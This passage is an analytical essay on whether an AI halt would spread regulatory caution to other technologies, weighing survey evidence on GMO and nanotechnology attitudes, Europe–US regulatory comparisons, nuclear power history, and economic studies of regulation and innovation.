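Computing is a problem for the theory that society feared all new technology, because people would then have feared computers too. Thiel can reply that software escaped regulation because it seemed harmless. That is plausible, but it means people feared technologies that looked dangerous rather than new technology in general.

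*The Enemies of Progress*, an essay against restricting AI, claims that people who let their imaginations run wild will end up with panic and authoritarian control, whatever the technology. Its examples include factory machines, nuclear energy and genetically modified crops, all of which many people feared. A fair test of this claim would also count inventions that people welcomed, such as antibiotics and mobile phones.

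The essay describes a second way that regulation can spread, which doesn't require people to fear technology in general. Inventors find that rules written for other fields restrict something they need, as when energy permits delay the power supply for AI. This depends on fields sharing materials, and it is how Carter's worry about bombs affected nuclear fuel.

Sunstein also points out in *The Paralyzing Principle* that every choice carries risks, so a government that took precautions against all of them would have to forbid every option, including doing nothing. A country that refuses nuclear power, for example, has to get its electricity some other way, and burning coal also kills people. Officials who believe in precaution therefore have to choose which risks to be cautious about.

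### A single dial of progress

In 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to explain why Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen had made what he thought were poor arguments against worrying about AI. He suggested that they saw society as having a single dial, which every restriction, whether on housing, energy or AI, turns down and every new freedom turns up.

People who think caution about one technology spreads to others may agree that the best policy would be to speed up nearly everything and make a narrow exception for dangerous AI. But they doubt that public debate can keep the exception narrow. They expect a campaign for it to make people and governments more cautious about technology in general, so they oppose the campaign even if some of its arguments are right.

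Cowen had taken a similar view during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Robin Hanson proposed allowing small groups to deliberately infect themselves under controlled conditions and in isolation. Cowen replied that governments could send the public only very blunt messages, so allowing these experiments would in practice mean letting the virus spread freely.

Mowshowitz thinks the dial contains a lot of truth, but he objects to treating it as the whole truth. He recalls that during the pandemic, people slowly learned to distinguish outdoor meetings from indoor ones and to worry less about surfaces. They learned this because some people kept asking for sensible precautions and opposing silly ones. If everyone had assumed such distinctions were hopeless, nobody would have pressed for them. He adds that someone who judges every argument by its effect on the dial will end up defending bad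 arguments.

Mowshowitz would support as much overall technological progress as is achievable in practice, even at some risk from AI. He thinks people who expect a prosperous future would make better decisions about AI and feel less pressure to race ahead with it. If he is right, faster progress in housing and energy would make a halt on AI easier to accept. Advocates of a halt would then have a practical reason to support other technologies, as many of them already do.

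One of his readers answered that societies had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping everything else. That is a good reply to the claim that societies have a single level of caution for all technologies, but restricting one technology could still slightly reduce support for others. If it does, people's opinions of different technologies should be correlated.

### Opinions of genetically modified food and nanotechnology

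Nanotechnology, which manipulates matter on the scale of atoms and molecules, let researchers study how people judge something they hardly know. In *Are attitudes toward labeling nano products linked to attitudes toward GMO* (2019), Akin, Yeo and colleagues asked a representative sample of American adults about nanotechnology and about GMOs, which were much more familiar. The survey had nearly 3,000 respondents, according to the university's press release, *Public opinion on GMOs might impact similar technologies in stores* (2018).

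Survey respondents were told that some scientists oppose labels on nanotechnology products because labels could confuse customers and raise prices, while others think consumers have a right to know. They were then asked how strongly they agreed that the products should have labels. Respondents who thought GMOs risky were more likely to want the labels, while those who saw benefits in GMOs were less likely to want them, even if they saw little benefit in nanotechnology itself.

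Akin and colleagues call this preliminary support for a spillover, in which people use their opinion of a familiar technology to judge an unfamiliar one. Their claim is reasonable, but the survey measured both opinions at once, so it can't show that one caused the other. Some people may want labels on everything because they like to know what they are buying. Wanting a label is also very different from wanting a ban.

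A general outlook could produce the same correlation. Ho, Scheufele and Corley (2010) surveyed 1,015 American adults for *Making sense of policy choices* and found that very religious people were less willing to fund nanotechnology, while people who deferred to scientists were more willing. Someone who trusts scientists will probably think better of both GMOs and nanotechnology, even if the first opinion has no effect on the second. Chuah, Leong and colleagues (2018) found more direct signs of a general outlook among 1,001 people in Singapore, whose attitudes to technology as a whole and preference for natural products helped predict whether they wanted to label or ban food made with nanotechnology.

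In an experiment published in 2009, Dan Kahan and colleagues gave some Americans a short, balanced account of nanotechnology's possible risks and benefits and told others almost nothing. The uninformed group's opinions differed little by cultural outlook. Among those who read the account, people who generally favoured commerce and industry became more positive about nanotechnology, and people who distrusted them became more negative. This is good evidence that people's existing general outlook shapes their opinions of a new technology, but the experiment did not test whether restricting one technology would change that outlook.

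A simple model separates the two claims. Suppose a person's wariness of technology *i* is

*A*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*G* + *u*ᵢ

Here *G* is the person's general wariness of technology, *u*ᵢ is their opinion of that technology alone, and *λ*ᵢ is how strongly *G* affects their attitude to it. If *A* and *G* each have a standard deviation of 1, and the *u*s are unrelated to *G* and to each other, the correlation between attitudes to two technologies is the product of their *λ*s. If *λ* were 0.5 for both AI and gene therapy, an invented value, the correlation would be 0.25.

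Suppose a halt makes people warier of AI. If it does so only by changing their separate opinion of AI, their attitude to gene therapy does not change. If it raises *G* by 0.2, their wariness of gene therapy rises by 0.1, which is small for one person but could matter in a close vote. A survey taken before the halt would show the same correlation of 0.25 in both cases, so critics cannot use surveys like Akin's to predict which will happen.

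Two other surveys of food technology give mixed results. Ho, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Past debates, fresh impact on nano-enabled food*, surveyed 1,000 people in Singapore, nearly a third of whom found genetically modified food unappealing. Respondents who disliked genetically modified food viewed food made with nanotechnology differently from those who liked genetically modified food. The researchers thought that views of one food technology might also affect views of later ones, since people link products that seem alike.

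NC State (2015) instead emphasises the differences, based on a national survey of 1,117 American consumers. Different considerations affected people's willingness to buy the two kinds of food, and a preference for labels on genetically modified food did not significantly predict whether they would buy it. But trust in the agencies that manage technology affected attitudes to both, so the survey does not show that people judged them independently.

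These studies also compare two food technologies. A correlation between opinions of modified maize and of nanoparticles in food is little evidence that opinions of AI and jet engines are linked. Researchers could test this better by surveying the same people before and after a government restricts one technology, and asking about distant technologies as well as similar ones. They could also randomly choose some people to read about an AI ban, then ask everyone about a new vaccine. If the readers were no more cautious about the vaccine than the others, the case for spread through attitudes would be much weaker.

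### Changing opinions of AI and nuclear power

R Street Institute's *We’re Ignoring the Innovation Crash* argues that Americans have stopped admiring innovation in general. It contends that scandals at technology companies made the public cynical, that politicians reflexively adopted that cynicism, and that legislators now write laws as if anything new were harmful until proven otherwise. A halt on AI might encourage caution in much the same way, except that the process would start with a ban rather than scandals.

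Most of the essay's evidence concerns AI and social media. It cites a survey by the public-relations firm Edelman in which 49 per cent of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17 per cent embraced it, compared with 10 per cent and 54 per cent in China. The essay also counts more than 1,100 AI bills before American legislatures, though many bills never become law. These figures show that many Americans distrust AI, but a claim about innovation in general needs evidence on other technologies.

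Americans have become more wary of AI while becoming more supportive of nuclear power. The Pew Research Center found that the share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025. In its energy surveys, support for building more nuclear power plants rose from 43 per cent in 2020 to 59 per cent in 2025. If one general attitude controlled both opinions, support for nuclear power should have fallen as concern about AI rose.

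A general attitude could still have had some effect. Worries about energy prices and climate change gave people separate reasons to like nuclear power in those years, and support might have grown even more if distrust of technology companies had not been growing too. But the surveys do show that particular reasons can easily outweigh any general trend, even for a technology as stigmatized as nuclear power.

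Europeans also distinguish between technologies. In a 2021 Eurobarometer survey, 92 per cent of people in the European Union expected solar energy to improve life over the next 20 years, compared with 61 per cent for AI. They can treat two uses of the same technique differently, too. In 2010, 70 per cent of Dutch people supported medical uses of genetic modification, but far fewer supported its use in food.

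### A random sample of risks in Europe and the United States

Government policy offers another test of general caution. People who say that Europe regulates early and the United States waits until harm appears are usually thinking of a few famous cases, such as genetically modified food. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tried to avoid choosing cases that fitted this view.

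The researchers collected 403 lists of risks, with 11,992 entries in total, from 252 publications, mostly academic studies of what people fear. They removed entries that were too vague or concerned places outside America and Europe, then merged those that meant the same thing, which left 2,878 distinct risks. They drew 100 of these at random and compared American and European rules on each for every year from 1970 to 2004.

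A risk scored +1 for each year in which the European rule was stricter, −1 if the American rule was stricter, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. Suppose Europe restricted a chemical in 1980 and the United States adopted an equally strict rule in 1990. The chemical would score +1 for ten of the 35 years and 0 for the rest, averaging 0.29. The average therefore depends on how early each side regulated as well as how strictly.

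Two researchers independently scored every risk and then discussed their disagreements. They also rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3, so that doubtful judgements could count for less. The weighted score is *s* × *c*/3, where *s* is the score and *c* is the confidence rating.

Over the whole period, the average score was almost zero (0.04 with the weights and −0.02 without them). The difference in caution between Europe and the United States was not statistically significant. The comparison also changed in many ways, as these counts show.

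| How American and European rules compared, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Moved back and forth, or followed another complex pattern | 12 |

Of the 35 risks that moved steadily in one direction, 21 moved towards stricter European rules and 14 towards stricter American ones. If Europe had become more cautious in general, most should have moved towards stricter European rules, but chance alone would produce a European majority at least this large about 15 per cent of the time if each risk were equally likely to move either way. Hammitt and colleagues found a slight shift towards greater European strictness after about 1990, equivalent to between three and six of the 100 risks changing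 from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

The shift towards stricter European rules was small, even though the precautionary principle was part of EU environmental law from 1992 and officials could have applied it widely. It was largest for ecological risks, whose average weighted score rose by 0.19 between the early 1970s and the early 2000s, compared with 0.07 for health risks and 0.05 for safety risks. These differences are uncertain because many risks belong to more than one group, but they suggest that caution grew most in the field the principle covered.

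Some features of the method make a general shift harder to find. For 12 of the 33 risks in the first row, the researchers found no regulation on either side and recorded a tie. They compared what the rules required but did not check whether anyone enforced them. They also counted every risk equally, however few people it affected, and their list included crime and sports as well as technologies.

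The scores' most serious limitation for the debate about AI is that they measure only the difference between Europe and the United States. If both had become much more cautious about everything, the average would have stayed at zero. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, describes something like this in the United States. From the late 1950s, they write, Congress created or strengthened agencies to protect people from dangerous drugs, pollution, unsafe workplaces and other hazards.

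Americans became more worried about pollution, consumer products and reactors in the same years, and Congress responded to each worry with its own laws and agencies. This looks like a general rise in caution, which makes it more believable that people's caution about different technologies comes from a shared attitude. But it is a poor precedent for an AI halt, because no ban on a single technology started it.

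### Vogel and the effect of mad cow disease

The political scientist David Vogel sees a much larger change than Hammitt and colleagues did. In *The Politics of Precaution* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), a summary of his book of the same name, he argues that American rules on health, safety and the environment were usually stricter than European ones between 1960 and 1990, and that European rules have usually been stricter since. He cites European restrictions on hormones in beef, genetically modified crops, industrial chemicals and hazardous materials in electronics.

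Vogel gives three causes. First, European voters became alarmed about risks more often than Americans did. Second, Republicans turned against new environmental rules in the mid-1990s, while European conservatives often supported them. Third, American officials increasingly had to produce a formal risk assessment before they acted, which guards against banning something harmless. Europeans had seen several policies fail because the rules were too weak, so they worried more about permitting something dangerous and adopted the precautionary principle. In a summary of his findings, the Scholars Strategy Network adds that Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, the same year that three countries with strong environmental policies, Sweden, Finland and Austria, joined the EU.

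Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, reply that Vogel mistook a few changes for a general shift. Only five of the 100 risks in their random sample changed from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. Their book, *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), adds a dozen detailed case studies. Europe became more cautious about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became more cautious about tobacco, fine particles in the air and terrorism.

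They also dispute one of Vogel's causes. The United States began requiring formal assessments of new regulations at least a decade before 1990, and the EU introduced its own in 2001. If these assessments restrain precaution, the timing does not fit a change that began around 1990.

Vogel answers that he wanted to study important risks caused by business, and that a random sample gives trivial risks too much weight. Wiener and colleagues checked the 80 or so business-caused risks in their sample. All five complete reversals were in this group, but they made up only 6 per cent of it.

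Nobody has measured the importance of each risk, so Vogel may be right that Europe became more cautious about the things that matter most to industry. His case is stronger than his critics allow. They say that the 5 or 6 per cent of risks behind the European trend would have to be many times more important than all the others. But that percentage is the moves in one direction minus the moves in the other, and most risks did not move at all. Using the earlier paper's counts, if the 21 risks that moved towards Europe were on average twice as important as the rest, the total shift would rise from 0.11 to about 0.31 on the scale from −1 to +1.

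Even then, Vogel's history supports the critics of an AI halt less than it first appears to. His best example of caution spreading to a different technology is mad cow disease. According to the LSE review, the 1990s crisis made Europeans distrust their regulators. Policymakers feared the public's reaction to further risks, so they became more cautious than the Americans about genetically modified food. The EU then approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, although those crops had nothing to do with the disease.

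Europeans lost trust because their governments had done too little about mad cow disease. British ministers had repeatedly told people that beef was safe, but in 1996 they had to admit that the disease had probably spread to humans. If this is how caution spreads, governments would be more likely to spread it to other technologies by allowing an AI disaster than by halting AI before one happened.

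A halt could affect trust in other ways. If people believed that officials had exaggerated the danger of AI, they might resist the next restriction on an unrelated technology. If companies secretly broke the halt and caused an accident, people might demand stricter rules everywhere because regulators had failed again. The mad cow case is evidence that distrust can spread from one product to another, but not that any strict rule will lead to more of them.

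Vogel and his critics also agree in rejecting the idea that Americans are naturally bold about technology and Europeans naturally timid. Americans and Europeans have each been cautious about different things at different times, which Thiel's account tends to obscure. A halt could therefore change a country's attitudes, and later events could reverse that change.

### Nuclear power and the rest of the economy

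After 1978, the United States did not complete a newly started nuclear power plant until 2023. In 1973 the government had expected nuclear power to supply more than half of American electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts suggests that someone told of this gap in 1978 might have assumed that only a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state could cause it. None of these happened, and other industries kept innovating.

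Heninger concludes that regulation can stop progress in one field while the rest of society carries on. His examples include geoengineering, where opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most research. Strict rules have also nearly ended trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, but companies still develop vaccines. He thinks people near San Francisco overestimate how much the economy depends on AI because software dominates their region, as people in Detroit in 1950 might have overestimated the importance of cars. The American information sector, which includes traditional media, accounts for about 5.5 per cent of the economy by his figures.

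The last comparison understates what a broad AI restriction could do, because industries outside the information sector also depend on software. Heninger's other examples are stronger evidence against his main target, the prediction that a halt must lead to dictatorship or collapse. He presents nuclear power as a possible future for AI and does not claim that effective bans happen by default.

But regulation can slow an economy's growth without stopping it. Heninger accepts that nuclear regulation probably reduced American growth. Suppose it cut growth in income per person from 2 per cent a year to 1.8 per cent. After 45 years, people would be about 8 per cent poorer than they would otherwise have been. They would still be more than twice as rich as at the start, so few would notice the loss.

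Those figures are only an illustration, and the loss could come from expensive electricity without any change in attitudes. To test whether caution spread, researchers would need to compare industries. They could check whether regulators tightened rules most in industries that shared agencies, critics or hazards with nuclear power, and did so after nuclear rules became stricter. If aircraft makers and drug companies faced new restrictions in the same years, separate worries about their products could explain that just as well.

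Thiel would add that "other industries" in Heninger's argument mostly means computing, because progress in physical technologies was disappointing. This is a serious objection to the claim that everything else carried on as before, but it is weaker support for the view that societies have one level of caution for all technologies. Computing became one of the most inventive industries in history during the decades when nuclear construction nearly stopped, so strict rules for one important technology did not prevent a permissive approach to another.

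### The direction of the rules in 2025 and 2026

Recent policy is a small test of whether governments tighten or loosen rules on AI and other technologies together. The table compares AI with three technologies that many governments had regulated strictly for decades.

| Technology | What governments did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025, but his government blocked Claude Fable in June 2026. California required the largest developers to publish safety plans. The EU began applying rules to general-purpose models and postponed others. | Mixed |
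| Nuclear power | The United States ordered faster licensing and a review of its radiation rules. Britain accepted plans to simplify regulation. | Looser |
| Gene-edited crops | The EU exempted many of them from its GMO rules, with effect from 2028. | Looser |
| Supersonic flight | In June 2025 President Trump ordered the American aviation regulator to lift its 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land. | Looser |

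A government's caution about one technology does not always match its caution about others. In 2025 the American government loosened its approach to AI, nuclear power and supersonic flight within a few months, and a general enthusiasm for technology or dislike of regulation could explain all three decisions. But in 2026 the same government blocked an AI model while it continued to speed up nuclear licensing, and EU legislators relaxed the rules on crops while European AI companies were still adjusting to new duties.

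A comparison of four technologies over two years can't settle the question, and none of these AI rules came close to a long halt. Governments also loosened rules on the other three technologies partly for separate reasons, such as the demand for electricity. The comparison is still evidence against the stronger claim that any tightening of AI rules quickly spreads to other fields.

President Trump's other decisions are also hard to explain by a single level of caution toward all technologies. In May 2025 he ordered both faster licensing of nuclear reactors and tighter limits on gain-of-function research. Earlier that year he had halted new leases for offshore wind farms, and in August his health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines. His supporters had different feelings about each of these technologies, and his policies followed those feelings closely.

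## How much of the slowdown in innovation regulation explains

Critics of a long AI halt treat the American economy since about 1970 as a warning. Federal regulation grew, and by several measures innovation slowed. If the new rules caused most of the slowdown, even a modest spread of precaution from AI to other industries could make people much poorer within a few decades. The harm would probably be smaller if they caused little of it.

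### Productivity growth

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is a rough guide to technological progress because it rises when workers get better machines or skills and when firms find better methods. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon estimated that it grew in the United States by an average of 2.8 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6 per cent a year from 1970 to 2014. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the first rate and in 44 years at the second.

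Gordon's explanation has little to do with regulation. Electricity, indoor plumbing and the car transformed daily life, but could do so only once. Computers and the internet brought a second burst of growth between about 1994 and 2004, which was shorter and affected less of what people do.

Productivity growth has since picked up again. Output per hour in American business outside farming has grown 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), in the Polish newspaper Parkiet, reports the latest official figures for single years, which are 3.2 per cent in 2024 and 2.3 per cent in 2025.

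Statisticians often revise these numbers. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in the second quarter at an annual rate of 1.4 per cent, and three months later the agency raised it to 2.1. The average since 2019 was 2.0 per cent until a revision in March (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). But revisions of this size would not erase the recovery, which took growth about halfway back to Gordon's earlier average, although his figures cover a slightly different part of the economy. Most of the rules the government had written since 1970 were still in force during the recovery, so they did not make faster growth impossible, though growth might have been faster still without them.

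### Research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb asked how much research it takes to keep an economy growing. They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If a country keeps growing at 2 per cent a year while its number of researchers doubles, each researcher contributes half as much growth as before. American research effort rose about 23-fold after the 1930s while growth slowed, so research productivity on this measure fell by a factor of about 41, or roughly 5 per cent a year. Chip makers also need more than 18 times as many researchers now as in the early 1970s to double the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace.

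Regulation doesn't easily explain the chip figures, because few laws restricted what a chip could do. The cause is less clear in medicine. Drug companies must run larger and more careful trials than they did in 1960. Some of the extra research behind each new drug therefore comes from stricter rules and some from harder science, and the equation can't separate the two.

### Disruptive papers and patents

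A third measure uses citations to estimate whether a discovery replaced earlier work or merely added to it. For each paper, researchers count the later papers that fall into three groups:

*CD* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

Here *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only the works in its list. If six later papers cite the paper alone, two cite both and four cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2) / 12, or 0.33. A score of 1 means that all of these later papers cite the paper and none cite its references.

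In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average score of papers fell by more than 90 per cent from 1945 to 2010, and that the average score of patents fell by nearly as much from 1980 to 2010. They analysed almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Many newspapers took the result as proof that science was running out of breakthroughs.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that the decline mostly reflected better record-keeping. If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero, so a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Such entries became rarer over time, which pulled the average down. A software fault had also omitted 972,161 papers that scored 1 from one of the original graphs. When Holst and colleagues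 removed all the works that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. They then checked 100 of the papers listed without references and found that 93 did have some.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had used a worse database for much of their analysis. That database included 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, which have no references. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked, 48 were also in the database behind the original result, which had the references for 45 of those 48. Some important papers have no references, including the 1935 paper that introduced quantum entanglement, so deleting every paper without them can remove real breakthroughs.

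More importantly, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with a correction that the critics had proposed. The score still fell, by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents, and both declines are very unlikely to be due to chance. They also cite nearly 100 other studies that found a decline, some of which did not use citation data.

Given the reply, some of the decline is likely real, but it seems to have been smaller than the original headlines implied. In the physical sciences, the uncorrected average fell from 0.36 to about zero, more than four times the corrected fall for papers in general. Part of that difference comes from adjustments for changing citation habits.

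Even the part of the decline that is real is hard to connect to regulation. Park and colleagues found the decline in every field they examined, although drug trials are heavily regulated and theoretical physics is barely regulated at all. They also mention studies in which young fields became more disruptive, including AI and fetal surgery, even though fetal surgery is subject to precaution.

### The formation of new firms

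New firms often bring new methods to market and push older firms to improve or close. The figures below come from *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018). The startup rate is the share of business locations that are new, and the job creation rate is the number of new jobs as a share of employment.

| Measure, United States | 1980s | Just before the 2008 recession |
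|---|---|---|
| Startup rate | 13.7% | 11.7% |
| Closure rate | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| Job creation rate | 18.9% | 15.8% |
| Job destruction rate | 16.1% | 13.4% |
| Firms less than five years old | nearly half | 39% |

Less turnover isn't always bad. If employers and workers have become better at finding each other, fewer people will need to change jobs. In the 1990s large retail chains replaced many small shops. This reduced the number of new retailers but made retailing more efficient, and nearly all of the growth in retail productivity came from more productive shops displacing less productive ones.

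The period after 2000 is more worrying. Ryan Decker and colleagues found that fewer young firms were growing very fast, and that this decline had spread to high-technology industries, which had previously escaped it. The decline partly reversed during the pandemic. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and well over 5 million in 2021, and applications remained high afterwards. Many of these businesses will never employ anyone, so the recovery in job-creating firms is smaller than the rise in applications.

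### Why the timing cannot identify the cause

The United States created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and a workplace safety agency soon after, and productivity growth slowed within a few years. Thiel's theory that people became afraid of technology depends on roughly the same dates.

Coincidences like this are common because any two quantities that each rise or fall steadily are strongly correlated. If regulation grows by 3 per cent every year while the startup rate falls by a tenth of a point every year, the correlation is close to −1 whatever the cause. The number of television channels would correlate with the startup rate just as strongly. Fifty years of annual data with a single change of direction, around 1970, are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

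Other things changed in the same years. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Years of schooling later rose more slowly, and fewer young people entered the workforce once the baby boomers had grown up. Productivity growth also slowed in western Europe and Japan, which had different laws but were also tightening their environmental rules.

In 2013 John Dawson and John Seater, using the page count of the federal rulebook as an annual measure of regulation, estimated that federal rules had reduced American growth by about two percentage points a year between 1949 and 2005. If so, the economy would otherwise have grown by more than 5 per cent a year for over half a century, far faster than any country at the technological frontier has sustained. Goldschlag and Tabarrok warn that a time series from one country can be badly biased, and the size of this estimate is a good reason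 to take their warning seriously.

A simple regulatory explanation does not fit the detailed timing well. Productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s and again after 2019, even though rules kept accumulating. The startup rate fell through the 1980s, just after Congress had lifted many controls on airlines, lorries and railways. Regulation could still have slowed growth in all these periods, but something else must explain the changes in direction.

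### An estimate for all federal regulation

The economists Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto produced the best-known estimate of what accumulated regulation costs. According to Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, they followed 22 American industries from 1977 to 2012 and concluded that regulation had slowed growth by an average of 0.8 per cent a year since 1980. They estimated that the economy would have been about 25 per cent larger in 2012 if the government had frozen its rules at their 1980 level.

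Coffey and colleagues started with a mathematical model in which firms invest in better products and new firms can enter the market. They used data on the 22 industries to estimate how additional rules changed the outcomes in the model, then ran it again with the number of rules held at the 1980 level. Using industry data is an improvement on a national time series because rules accumulated faster in some industries than in others.

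The White House Council of Economic Advisers used an earlier version of this estimate to argue that deregulation would raise growth, as Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth* points out.

The main weakness is the final stage. Nobody has observed a modern American economy with the rules of 1980, so the 25 per cent result cannot be checked directly and depends on the model being right about conditions far outside the data. Output is also an incomplete measure of regulation's effects, because a rule that prevents lung disease benefits people even if it adds nothing to GDP.

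The estimate also looks too large. Gordon's figures imply that productivity growth fell by 1.2 percentage points after 1970. If all of the estimated 0.8 points came through productivity, regulation would explain two-thirds of that fall, leaving only a third for ageing, harder research and everything else. Productivity growth was also already low in the 1970s, before most of the rules that Coffey and colleagues blame existed.

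Comparisons between countries have produced much smaller estimates. Bruegel quotes one in which a reform that moves a country ten points on an index of regulation changes output per person by between −1.4 and 3.5 per cent, a range that includes zero. Because countries differ in many ways besides regulation, this comparison does not refute the estimate by Coffey and colleagues, but it makes that estimate look high.

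### French firms with 49 employees

French law provides a cleaner test, because many of its labour rules apply once a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. A firm with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to grow. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to study how regulation affects patenting. A 2019 draft of the paper covered more than 150,000 firms between 1994 and 2007, according to ITIF (2021), an American think tank.

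The share of firms that innovate dropped sharply just below the threshold. Firms of that size might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the rules, so Aghion and colleagues also tested how firms responded when demand grew in the foreign markets they already exported to. Firms usually innovated more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less. A French manufacturer has little influence over how fast foreign demand grows, which makes it more likely that the rules caused the difference.

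Aghion and colleagues then used a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. The rules acted like a tax of about 2.6 per cent on profits. They reduced innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. In an earlier version, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021) estimated the reduction at 5.4 per cent, with four-fifths of the loss coming from less innovation at each firm rather than from fewer or smaller firms.

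The evidence is strong for firms close to the 50-employee threshold but weaker for the economy as a whole. France's largest companies are already well above the threshold, but the model assumes that the rules still discourage them from innovating because each further expansion brings extra costs. If that effect is smaller than assumed, the national loss is also smaller than the model estimates.

Aghion and colleagues also found that the French rules led to fewer small improvements but no fall in the most original patents, perhaps because a firm that is going to cross an expensive threshold wants a success big enough to justify the expense. Precautionary rules could have the opposite effect, because requiring proof of safety is hardest on inventions with no safety record, and those tend to be the most original.

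Other research on labour law shows that regulation can encourage innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite work in which innovation rose in American states that made dismissal harder, possibly because employees with secure jobs put more effort into new ideas. But they also cite a case in which innovation increased after a Spanish reform relaxed a rule based on firm size. The details of a law seem to matter at least as much as the amount of regulation.

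### Did heavily regulated industries slow down more?

If regulation caused the decline in new firms, the decline should have been larger in industries that acquired more rules. Comparing industries is a better test than checking whether the decline coincided with growing regulation because, as *Is Entrepreneurship in Decline?* notes, American regulation grew at different rates in different industries. Goldschlag and Tabarrok made this comparison across 75 industries from 1999 to 2013.

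They measured regulation with RegData, a database that counts words such as "must" and "prohibited" in the federal rulebook. Software estimates which industries each passage affects. By this measure waste management has more than ten times as much regulation as courier services. Goldschlag and Tabarrok then estimated

*Y* = *a* + *b* ln(*R*) + year effect + industry effect + error

where *Y* is an industry's startup rate and *R* is its regulation. The industry effect allows for permanent differences, such as restaurants always opening and closing more often than power stations. The year effect allows for events that affect everyone, such as a recession. The remaining question is whether an industry's startup rate fell when its own rules grew faster than those of other industries.

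They found no evidence that regulation reduced startups. Their estimate of *b* was 0.66, which would mean that regulation slightly increased startups, but the standard error was 1.04, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. The results were much the same when they allowed two years for rules to take effect and when they measured job creation or destruction instead of startups. Industries that bought from heavily regulated suppliers had somewhat higher startup rates. Tabarrok is a prominent critic of the FDA, so he probably would have preferred a different result.

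The study found no significant effect, but that does not prove there was none. The 95 per cent range for *b* is about −1.4 to 2.7. Regulation in the average industry grew by about 3.3 per cent a year. At that pace from 1980 to 2007, the lowest value in the range would imply that regulation reduced the startup rate by about 1.2 points, out of an actual fall of 2.0. On this evidence, regulation is unlikely to have been the main cause of the fall, but it could have contributed substantially.

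The findings also depend on the method. Other economists using the same regulatory data have found that more rules were associated with fewer startups when they let the effect differ between industries and over time. This assumption is reasonable, since a rule about explosives matters more to a mine than a rule about record-keeping does to a bank. But it also gives researchers more ways to find a relationship, so a result that appears only under this assumption deserves some caution.

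The study's most important limitation for the argument about an AI halt is the year effect. If officials became more cautious about every industry at once, the year effect would absorb the change and *b* would not capture it. Goldschlag and Tabarrok provide evidence against damage from rules aimed at particular industries, but they can't rule out damage from a general change in attitude. They also omit state and local rules, such as zoning and occupational licences, which may be a bigger obstacle to someone opening a small business.

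### Other explanations for the slowdown

Harder research problems could explain much of the slowdown in discovery. As a field grows, newcomers must learn more before they can contribute, and they must specialise more narrowly. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues report that between 1945 and 2010 scientific teams became much larger and scientists increasingly cited older papers. Both trends could have other causes, however, including cheap communication and online archives that make old papers easy to find.

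Population change is a strong explanation for the decline in new firms. When the workforce grows quickly, existing firms can't absorb all the new workers, which leaves room for new employers, and that room shrinks as growth slows. Fatih Karahan, Benjamin Pugsley and Ayşegül Şahin estimated that slower growth in the labour supply explains about 60 per cent of the fall in the American startup rate. They compared states whose workforces grew at different speeds, which makes their result more convincing than one that relies on national timing. Halting AI would not make the population older, so the share of the decline caused by demography is not evidence about the effects of precautionary regulation.

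Market concentration is a third possible explanation for the slowdown. A company that dominates its industry has less reason to innovate and may buy or crowd out smaller rivals. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argue that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading firms to the rest, which protects the leaders. The Tribune reports that workers received 53.0 per cent of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Rising market power would lower that share, but so would automation.

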